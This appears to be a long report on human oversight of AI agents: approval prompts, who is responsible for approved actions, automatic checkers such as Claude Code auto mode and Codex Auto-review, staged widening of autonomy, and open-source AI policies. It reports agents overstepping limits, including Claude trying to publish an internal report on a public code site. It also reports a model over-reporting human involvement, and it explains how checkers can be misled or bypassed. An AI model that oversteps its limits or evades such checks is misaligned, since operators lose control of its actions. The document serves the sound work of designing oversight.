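Assigning tools to classes also takes judgment. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI assistant's help and agreed with the project's draft list on only 75, usually choosing a stricter class when they differed. To supplement fixed classes, IMDA suggests having a person approve unusual behavior, such as an agent opening a database outside its job, and letting users set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount.

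A working system can be much simpler than this table. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. In the setting that requires approval, the agent reads logs and edits files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because some files there control the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off questions about routine commands.

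Commercial products don't always allow such distinctions. Michael and Roesner examined five products in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions for the browser. A company that wants to use the table above may therefore have to build some of the controls itself.

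### Four points where a person can step in

Before the agent starts, the user can approve its plan. In the auditor example, the plan might be to match the invoices, calculate the totals and email them. The user can check the intended steps and the recipient, and catch a misunderstanding before anything irreversible happens. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. But the user can't yet see what the agent will find. The vendor's note changes what the agent does only after the user has approved a sensible plan.

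When the user approves each action, the decision comes much closer to the moment of harm. The user sees a request to send report.csv to the auditor and can still refuse. But earlier actions have already taken effect, and the request may include no information about them. In this case the important step was copying the raw rows, which looked harmless because the file hadn't been sent anywhere.

This kind of approval also needs someone to be available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent on a long job can pause, notify someone by email or Slack, and resume after approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that agents can stall indefinitely if nobody has set a time limit or a fallback. The safe fallback is to leave the action undone and pass the request to someone else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rules out approval for each action when a competent person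 needs more time to review it than the situation allows. The organization must then either let the system act without approval or not automate the action.

Interrupting a run means watching the agent work and stopping it when something looks wrong. The user can see the steps as they happen, including the copying of the raw rows, but has to notice a problem in time. Stopping the agent can't undo an email it has already sent, and the agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

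Experienced users still seem to prefer this approach. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's researchers therefore argue that requiring approval of every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right for editing code in a project with saved versions. The argument is much less convincing for payments and outside email, where people may not notice a problem until the action is complete.

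The last chance for a person to review the work is when it is finished. A pull request shows the reviewer all the proposed code changes together, usually with test results, before any of them reach the live product. This gives a better view of the result than approving edits one at a time. But a pull request shows only the code. If the agent also sent data to an outside site or deleted a test database, the reviewer may see no trace of it, and rejecting the pull request won't undo it.

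Reviewing finished work is therefore safest when the agent's output stays private until a person releases it. A pull request does this for code, and a drafts folder does it for email. If the office agent could only save its message to the auditor as a draft, the user could open the attachment and see the raw rows before sending it.

### What an approval request should show

A typical request in the auditor example would be "Send report.csv to the auditor?" This identifies the action but leaves out the facts that make it wrong. Hossain and colleagues designed a fuller request that a trusted recorder assembles from what the agent actually did, without relying on the agent's own account. It shows:

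- the user's original instruction, word for word, including the limit to summary totals
- the exact action, with the tool, the file and the recipient
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones, which is that a file built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor
- the recorded events behind that statement, which the reviewer can open and check, with any missing evidence marked as missing

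A good request also needs a line on how to undo the action, which their design principles don't cover. For the auditor's email, it should state that nobody can recall the file once it's sent. For a hotel booking, it should give the cancellation fee and deadline.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 actions, half of them unsafe. People who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe actions. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, since those who saw a plain log in time order approved 32.5 percent. The full version, which organized the facts around the action's effect, lowered the rate to 24 percent, but the study was too small to rule out chance for this further drop. The full version did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

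Better requests take longer to review. The median decision took 33 seconds with the full version and 16 with the short prompt, and people also approved slightly fewer of the safe actions. This is acceptable for a payment but would be intolerable for every calendar change. IMDA advises keeping requests short and clear and warns against handing reviewers long logs or raw data. A sensible compromise is a sentence on the combined effect, with the evidence one click away, though a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer.

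The wording of the question matters too. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever a model stopped to ask a question. Models that had simply asked for permission went on to act 97.5 percent of the time, but those that had asked about timing acted only a third of the time, because a plain yes didn't answer their question. A model seeking approval should therefore ask only for permission.

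An approval should also cover only what the person saw. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system for customer service agents in which software between the agent and its tools writes the confirmation request. Each confirmation permits one action, once, and the software has to ask again if the action or its consequences change. A customer who gives a reason for canceling an order hasn't yet agreed to the cancellation.

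### Who answers for an approved action

Suppose an employee approves the request "Send report.csv to the auditor?" and this sends the raw invoices outside the company. The employee may have had no practical way to learn what was in the file, so it may be unfair to blame them just because the records show they approved it.

Shabad (2026) argues in *The three-year test* that people can answer for a decision only if they understood the context, weighed the trade-offs and could have chosen differently. Executable Company's *Responsibility Before Automation* calls an approver who doesn't meet that standard a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without having had much control over it. The approver may have lacked the evidence, the time to investigate, the expertise to recognize the problem or a real right to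 refuse.

When one of these was missing, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the approval step or decided to rely on it. In the auditor example, somebody chose a prompt that didn't show what was in the file. If the prompt had shown that the file contained raw invoice rows and included the instruction against sending them, an employee with time to read it and the authority to refuse would deserve some of the blame. This is a moral standard, and a court or a contract may divide liability differently.

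Moving responsibility away from the approver can leave nobody responsible. AIhub describes what the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems accountable for it. To prevent this, IMDA recommends assigning duties beforehand. In its example, senior leaders decide what the agent may be used for, product teams design and test it, security teams set the basic protections, and users follow the policies and report problems. IMDA also recommends training approvers to recognize common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight works.

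Such audits should count the mistakes reviewers correct as well as those they miss. AIhub points out that people in the crumple zone quietly prevent many failures, and that the AI then gets credit for reliability. A company that looks only at the results could mistake its reviewers' work for the agent's and remove the reviewers.

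## Letting automatic checks replace most approvals and widening authority by stages

Approval requests slow work down even when almost every answer is yes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have stopped the work until a person answered, often over a routine network request or a short script. OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead, and it approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

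Someone who has to answer 720 requests to catch seven bad ones will probably stop reading them closely. An automatic checker doesn't get tired, and it is available at 3 a.m. during an agent's long job. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, the company's checker blocked far more dangerous commands than the people did. Supporters of this approach would reserve human review for the few decisions that need it. They would also give an agent more authority as its record improves, as a manager does with a new employee.

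### How people remove their own limits

A major argument for automatic checks is that people bypass approval prompts that annoy them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

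Many of these rules are very broad. Five percent of users allow any shell command. Another 43 percent allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files, read keys or start other programs. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Even if they cover only those who wrote rules, nearly a quarter of all users had in effect stopped reviewing shell commands.

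Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Some of this is harmless, such as clicking "don't ask again" for a command that only runs tests, and Anthropic accepts bypassing in a disposable, isolated environment. The figures don't separate these cases from those in which a developer turns off every check on a working laptop.

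Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, and one person's settings always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with its protections off.

The right comparison for an automatic checker therefore depends on the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the company's checker as a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

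### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode has a second model answer most of the permission prompts that a person would otherwise see. Suppose the developer's agent is fixing the login bug in this mode. According to Anthropic, each tool call goes through the following steps:

1. Claude Code applies the fixed rules that the developer and employer have written, which can refuse an action, force a prompt or allow the action without review. On entering auto mode, it sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as the one for "python", and restores it when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules, such as one for running the project's tests, still apply.
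2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project without consulting the checker, since version control can usually reverse a bad edit. Edits to certain protected files, including the agent's own settings, still go to the checker. The first time the agent tries to read something outside the project, Claude Code asks the user.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In the first stage, the checker gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
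4. If the first stage flags the action, the checker looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This second stage exists to remove false alarms.
5. If the checker allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around it.
6. Before the agent reads the result of an action, a separate program scans it for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious.

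In the login fix, the checker doesn't review the agent's edit, or the test runs if a narrow rule covers them. It may have nothing to review until the agent uploads its changes and opens a pull request, and the checker normally allows both.

The second stage reduces false alarms, which would otherwise bring back the interruptions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The two stages together blocked only 0.4 percent of them, but also missed more of the dangerous ones.

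After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's original version ended such a run, but the current one only refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The checker still reviews each further attempt, but an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions no longer has to stop when running unattended.

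Narrow rules leave another gap, because a rule that allows a test command may also allow an option or script that the rule's author never considered, and the checker won't review it. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the checker, which adds some delay.

### What the checker sees

The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's requested actions (apart from simple lookups such as file reads) and the project's standing instructions file. It does not read the agent's own explanations or the results of its actions. The current documentation describes these inputs for checks sent by the developer's copy of Claude Code, but Anthropic's servers now do the checking in many sessions.

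Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations from the checker so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It withheld the results because an attacker's text usually arrives in them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website, the checker doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which is enough to block it.

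Anthropic also tried giving the checker more or less information. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the actions to read, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

The restriction leaves the checker without some facts it needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts in other ways. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself looks for such work and shows the checker the result.

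An agent can pass part of a job to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as if a user had written them. The checker therefore reviews the instructions before the handover, when it can still compare them with what the real user asked for. It also reviews the second agent's actions and adds a warning to the final report if something looks wrong.

### What a user can and cannot permit

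By default, the checker treats only what the user asked for as authorized. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. A developer who wants the agent to force-push, which can overwrite other people's changes, has to name the branch, because "you can force-push" is too general. That approval normally covers one action.

Developers can also add limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the checker blocks uploads until the developer lifts the restriction. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message containing the restriction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

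Some actions stay blocked whatever the user types. By default, the checker never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination that the user hasn't set up as trusted. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

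Claude Code has a separate check for commands that would delete a home directory or an entire disk. In a terminal, it asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the check doesn't recognize every such command.

The absolute rules also depend on the settings. An organization can add its own, but anyone who replaces the built-in list without copying the default rule into the new one loses that rule. Most other blocks, such as those on production releases, are weaker, and a developer can write an exception that overrides the employer's block. The employer's firmest option is an ordinary rule that denies the action before the checker reviews it.

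### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans on August 14. Large companies and developers who paid by use had to turn it on at first, but later versions made it the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan.

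On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again starting with the individual and Team plans. This extended the approach beyond programmers. Some sessions still start in manual mode, including those at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for protected health information. Employers can turn auto mode off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

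Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users still review certain work themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches to manual mode and reads each review before it goes out.

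Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks every action himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their praise is weak evidence. Their exceptions are more informative because they mainly cover the actions that are hardest to undo.

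### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It also replaces the person with a second model, but it relies much more on the sandbox. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and the second model reviews only requests to go beyond it and other actions that would normally need a person's approval. OpenAI estimates that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

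| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to leave the sandbox, and others that need approval |
| Reads the user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Reads the results of actions | No | Yes |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
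| At the limit | Asks the user, if one is present | Stops the turn |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore check whether abc123 really was the user's job. But text planted in a result can then reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

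Auto-review also can't catch anything that happens inside the sandbox, so it is less effective if the sandbox's boundary is badly drawn. If auto-review has to check too many routine actions, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

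### Whether it produces more work

Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. Until August, developers had to opt in, and those who did were probably already using agents heavily. Busy developers have more reason to get rid of approval prompts, and teams with good automatic tests can worry less about the risk. Both groups would probably have shipped more pull requests anyway.

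Pull requests are also a poor measure of output, because agents can split the same work into smaller pieces, and each one takes up a colleague's time. Anthropic could have measured the effect of auto mode by turning it on for a random selection of teams and counting the changes still in use some weeks later. The staggered launch allows a weaker test, which is to compare how output changed among Team customers, who switched in August, and Enterprise customers, who still had to opt in.

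Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That is to be expected after removing most of the interruptions, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the extra work was useful.

### How much independence people gave agents before auto mode

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the fullest account of how people supervise agents, predates auto mode. It drew on millions of interactions. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, but they couldn't link those calls into sessions.

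The median turn, measured from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted, took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The same study found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering the setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

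Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or correct something. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

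The customers' agents had less human supervision on harder tasks. Humans had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones and 73 percent overall. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard made 80 percent of the calls. A Claude model made these judgments and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

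Anthropic's most disputable conclusion is that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence:

- The longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were making fuller use of abilities the models already had.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
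- The research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, far longer than almost any run in Claude Code.

The METR comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure is the time the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for tasks the model completes half the time, which is a poor standard for letting it do important work unsupervised. The staff figures are better evidence, but newer models were released during those months and could explain both changes.

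The study makes it likely that agents could have finished more work unaided. It doesn't show that they could have done so safely, because agents that finish more tasks may still cause an occasional disaster.

### Starting small and widening by stages

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "progressive deployment", in which an organization starts an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks with limited access. The organization then widens the agent's access and independence in steps, evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand them and when to pull back after a failure. The agencies also recommend that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, and that agents never be able to change their own privileges.

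Clinton's advice to security chiefs is similar but more concrete. Before approving an agent, his team asks four questions:

- What does it read that an attacker could have written?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How much damage could it do if it went wrong?
- Could the security team see what it did and distinguish its actions from a person's?

Anthropic then normally turns the agent on for a small group, monitors its activity logs and expands access from there. Clinton also wants companies to plan in advance how they would restrict the agent. They should be able to block changes through one connected service, remove access from one group of users, or cut off connected services for everyone at once. He cites a survey in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, which is far too slow for software that can take hundreds of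 actions in an hour.

Several writers have proposed scales for the stages. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, uses six:

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Assist | Makes suggestions | Decides on each one |
| 1. Supervised action | Edits files and runs commands | Approves anything consequential |
| 2. Scoped delegation | Completes a bounded task | Stays nearby and checks the evidence |
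| 3. Goal-driven | Keeps trying until it meets a measurable goal | Sets the goal and the stopping point |
| 4. Parallel delegation | Works alongside other agents on separate parts | Divides the work and reviews each part |
| 5. Managed by exception | Assigns work to other agents and checks it | Sets policy and handles what goes wrong |

The top two levels add agents instead of letting one agent do more, and Osmani recommends making only one of these changes at a time. The right level depends on how well someone can check and undo the work, not on how important the task sounds. By this reasoning, an agent rewriting a payment system with strong tests and a clean way to undo the changes may deserve more independence than one writing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

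Osmani also warns against treating a high level as a mark of status. A team can decide whether an agent is ready for the next level by measuring how often people interrupt it, how much of its work they have to redo and how many faults they find only after accepting the work.

For the office agent that answers customers' email, the stages might look like this. The numbers are only illustrative:

1. **Pilot:** for six weeks, the agent drafts replies for four employees, who read and send every message. The company records each correction.
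2. **First widening:** if employees have sent at least 95 percent of several hundred delivery-date replies unchanged, and none contained a serious error, the agent may send that kind of reply to existing customers by itself. Everything else remains a draft.
3. **Later widening:** the company adds one kind of message at a time, each on its own record.
4. **Withdrawal:** the agent goes back to drafting if it sends anything to the wrong person, if its activity log has a gap, or if the company changes the model behind it.

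A new model should trigger a review because it can behave differently with the same permissions, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did when it asked another agent for a fix. The company should also decide in advance who can order a withdrawal. Otherwise, the decision may fall to employees who have come to depend on the agent.

### What a clean record leaves out

A good record on easy tasks is weak evidence about rare and costly failures. If an agent completes 1,000 similar tasks without a serious error, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, an agent that sends 10,000 emails a year would send about 30 with serious errors.

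Even this calculation is too optimistic, because most of the 1,000 tasks may not have tested irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 percent of the customers' tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions without a failure would include about eight irreversible ones. Eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 percent for irreversible actions.

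The calculation also assumes that future work resembles past work, but widening an agent's authority changes the work. Attackers make past work an even worse guide, because reading 1,000 honest emails doesn't show how an agent would respond to a malicious one. An attacker can also wait until the agent has enough access to be worth attacking.

A long run of successes can make people careless. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but he stands by his prediction of "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a seal failed. Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and NASA had kept launching.

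One response is to create the rare cases deliberately. Trębacz and colleagues did this because ordinary work at OpenAI contained too few dangerous situations to test their reviewer. A company could similarly send its email agent fake invoices and planted instructions before letting it reply to strangers. Such tests are worth running, but the agencies behind the May guidance warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The agencies also consider current tests so sensitive to small changes that reliable validation is "nearly impossible", which is hard to reconcile with their advice to use evaluation to decide when to widen access.

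Another response is to limit how much authority an agent can gain by performing well. The agencies still recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, and they want a person to approve high-impact actions however well the agent has done. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports later Australian advice that keeps the approval requirement but allows autonomy to grow as confidence and assurance mature. Under that advice, the email agent could eventually answer routine questions without approval, but it would still need a person's approval to pay an invoice, even after a thousand good replies.

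## Keeping AI out of some tasks altogether

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organizations consider reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive processes, which may be safer than handing them to an agent. Suppose an office wants an agent to compile a weekly report from five departments' spreadsheets. The agent would need access to all five. If nobody reads the report, the office can stop producing it. If one manager wants one number from it, a shared formula may be enough.

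A task's risk depends partly on what the agent doing it is connected to. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent has the seemingly harmless job of sorting customer support tickets and looking up account details. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent and from there reaches neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies want designers to make sure that an agent approved for low-risk work can't move into riskier work on its own.

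The same document explains how to control high-stakes actions, such as by requiring several agents and a person to agree, so it is evidently meant in part for readers who will go beyond low-risk tasks. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, it advises organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment ahead of efficiency. This caution is based on what might go wrong, which better technology could address.

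### A fix that passes every check

Other objections would remain even if all the controls worked and nothing went wrong. For example, they would still apply if the coding agent fixed the login bug in a sandbox that held no credentials, an automatic checker reviewed its commands, the tests passed, and the developer read every line before opening a pull request.

If the login code belongs to an open-source project, which publishes its code and invites changes from anyone, the maintainers may still refuse the fix. They may not want code whose origin nobody can establish, or they may have hoped that the developer would learn how the software works by fixing it. Limiting what the agent can reach and do can't resolve either objection, because the maintainers object to the code it submits or to the developer not having done the work.

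Open-source projects are a good place to study such objections because they publish their rules and argue about them in public.

### Where the code came from

Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has one of the broadest bans. In April 2024 its council voted to forbid contributions made with the help of AI language tools, and Górny (2024) reported that the vote was unanimous. Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, quality and ethics as the reasons.

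The copyright argument is that generated text might infringe someone else's copyright and might also weaken Gentoo's own copyright claims. The second risk matters because Gentoo relies on copyleft licenses, which let anyone change and share the code as long as they pass it on under the same terms. Those terms can't be enforced on AI-written code if nobody owns its copyright.

On quality, the council accepts that careful people can get good help from language models, but it doesn't want to rely on contributors being careful, because developers and users would have to find the mistakes of those who weren't. It also objects on ethical grounds to AI companies' training on copyrighted work, heavy use of energy and water, and harm to employees, and to the use of their products by spammers and scammers.

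The ban covers only what people contribute to Gentoo. The project still packages AI software, as well as programs whose own developers used AI, so AI-written code can reach Gentoo's users anyway. The council can revisit the ban for any tool that doesn't raise these concerns.

NetBSD, another operating system, already required its developers to check the license of any code they hadn't written and to confirm with the author that none of it was copied. NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) records that the project extended this rule to language models in May 2024. The rule presumes that their output is "tainted code", which a developer may not add without written approval from the project's core team. The older rule has developers ask the author about the code's origin, which is awkward with AI output because a model can't reliably identify what it drew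 on.

The QEMU project, which develops a program that lets one computer imitate another, made the legal argument in most detail. Everyone who submits a patch, or proposed change, must sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to contribute it. People who build on earlier work certify that, to the best of their knowledge, its license allows this. QEMU's *Code provenance* says it is unclear how anyone could certify this for a model's output. Training data often includes material under restrictive terms, and even open-source licenses can conflict with QEMU's own.

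Until December 2026, QEMU declined any contribution that its developers knew or suspected contained AI output. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output ended up in the patch.

A sandboxed agent with no network connection or credentials can still reproduce a passage from its training data, and a reviewer is unlikely to recognize the copied text.

### What a review costs and what it buys

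QEMU never banned AI from its bug tracker, and *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes the results. Bug reports began increasing faster around March 2026. By June the project had to change how it received security reports, because the old address depended on one volunteer who couldn't keep up. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes.

Better models have made some of this work harder because poor reports are now more plausible. Developers take longer to recognize them and worry about missing a real fault among them. Bennée cites one report of nearly 4,000 words that came with its own test program. Its finding, which takes a while to reach, is that QEMU can shut down if someone tampers with the data it receives while moving a virtual machine. Deciding whether that matters will probably take an expert. Nearly half of the open confidential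 reports concern neglected parts of the code, so nobody is likely to look at those reports.

QEMU's developers are now trying out language models to sort the reports and send them to the right person, but somebody still has to read each report and decide what to do.

Reviewing a stranger's work has traditionally helped software projects gain long-term contributors. Some people who send QEMU one small fix stay and take on bigger jobs, and Bennée says this is how the project tries to sustain its community of developers. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, similarly explains that contributing to the programming language Rust partly means joining the people who build it. Spending an hour correcting a newcomer's patch may be an inefficient way to fix one bug, but it can be worthwhile if the newcomer goes on to fix many more.

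That return disappears when the newcomer pastes the reviewer's comments into a chatbot and sends back whatever it produces. Nelson, who wrote the policy that five Rust teams adopted in 2026 for the project's main repository, lists this habit as one of the three main problems it addresses. The second is that polished work doesn't show effort or understanding as it once did, so reviewers can no longer take a tidy patch as a sign that its author thought about the problem. The third is that Rust was already short of reviewers before AI made code easier to write.

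Nelson accepts some uses of AI. Nelson thinks people who draft a message in their own language and have a model translate it are respecting the community.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses the same certificate as QEMU but allows AI-written code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from signing patches because only a human can legally certify where a patch came from. It requires the person who submits the patch to review all the AI-generated code, comply with the license and take full responsibility for the result. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of senior developers, who also agreed that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome.

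The two projects disagreed about what a signature can achieve. QEMU doubted that anyone could honestly vouch for the origin of a model's output. The kernel project lets people vouch for it and holds them responsible if they are wrong. As with approving an agent's actions, a signature establishes who is responsible for a mistake but doesn't show whether a passage copies someone else's code.

Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had Claude Code write a fix for an old performance problem, along with its tests and initial documentation. He directed the work and ran the speed tests himself. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in a certain order, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. Torvalds handed the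 work to a developer who had worked on the same problem before.

The review caught the fault, which supports the kernel's rule. But if Torvalds's AI-assisted patch needed that much attention, patches from people who know the kernel less well will probably need more.

### How common bans are

Most projects with a written rule on AI allow AI help. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories by user stars, counting only original projects with at least 100 recorded changes, at least one of them in 2026. They searched each project's contribution guidelines and any separate AI policy files for rules on AI.

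Of the 118 policies found, 51 percent welcome AI help, 27 percent permit it without encouraging it, and 22 percent discourage it.

That last figure is a share of the policies and represents 26 repositories, or 2.6 percent of the sample. Hora and Robbes found no rule at all for 882 of the repositories, though some of their maintainers may still reject AI-written work when they see it. The "discouraged" group includes both mild policies and bans. The social network Mastodon says it generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted contributions, while the file-sharing program copyparty forbids AI-written code outright.

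A project can allow AI help without allowing agents. About three-quarters of the policies require a human to take part in the contribution. Astral, which makes the Python tool uv, supports using AI to write code but bans autonomous agents. About half of the policies require people to disclose their use of AI, although this count seems slightly too high because it includes the software framework Electron, which only encourages disclosure.

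The study covers popular projects on GitHub, so its findings may not apply to smaller projects or those hosted elsewhere. A second survey, RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), covers a wider range of projects but is less systematic. An analyst at the research firm collected the policies they could find and added others that readers suggested. The list grew from 32 organizations to more than 80, of which 72 had formal policies. Unusual or controversial policies are more likely to be noticed and added, so the share of bans on the list doesn't show how common bans are overall.

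The survey is more useful for its account of people's reasons. RedMonk read each policy and rated how strongly it emphasized quality, copyright and ethics. Most policies emphasized code quality and the burden on reviewers more than legal concerns. RedMonk acknowledges that these ratings are one reader's judgment, but they fit what Bennée and Nelson describe.

RedMonk also found that bans were once concentrated in low-level software such as operating systems, where reviewers are scarcest, but now also cover the image editor GIMP, the game engine LÖVE and the code-hosting software Forgejo.

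In late 2026, projects were still reconsidering their rules on AI, some to loosen them and others to tighten them. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that Libreboot, which makes the software that starts up a computer, ended its total ban in November. It now aims to reduce AI-written code but allows exceptions. A few weeks earlier, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* (2026) had proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS.

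### Which reasons would outlast better models

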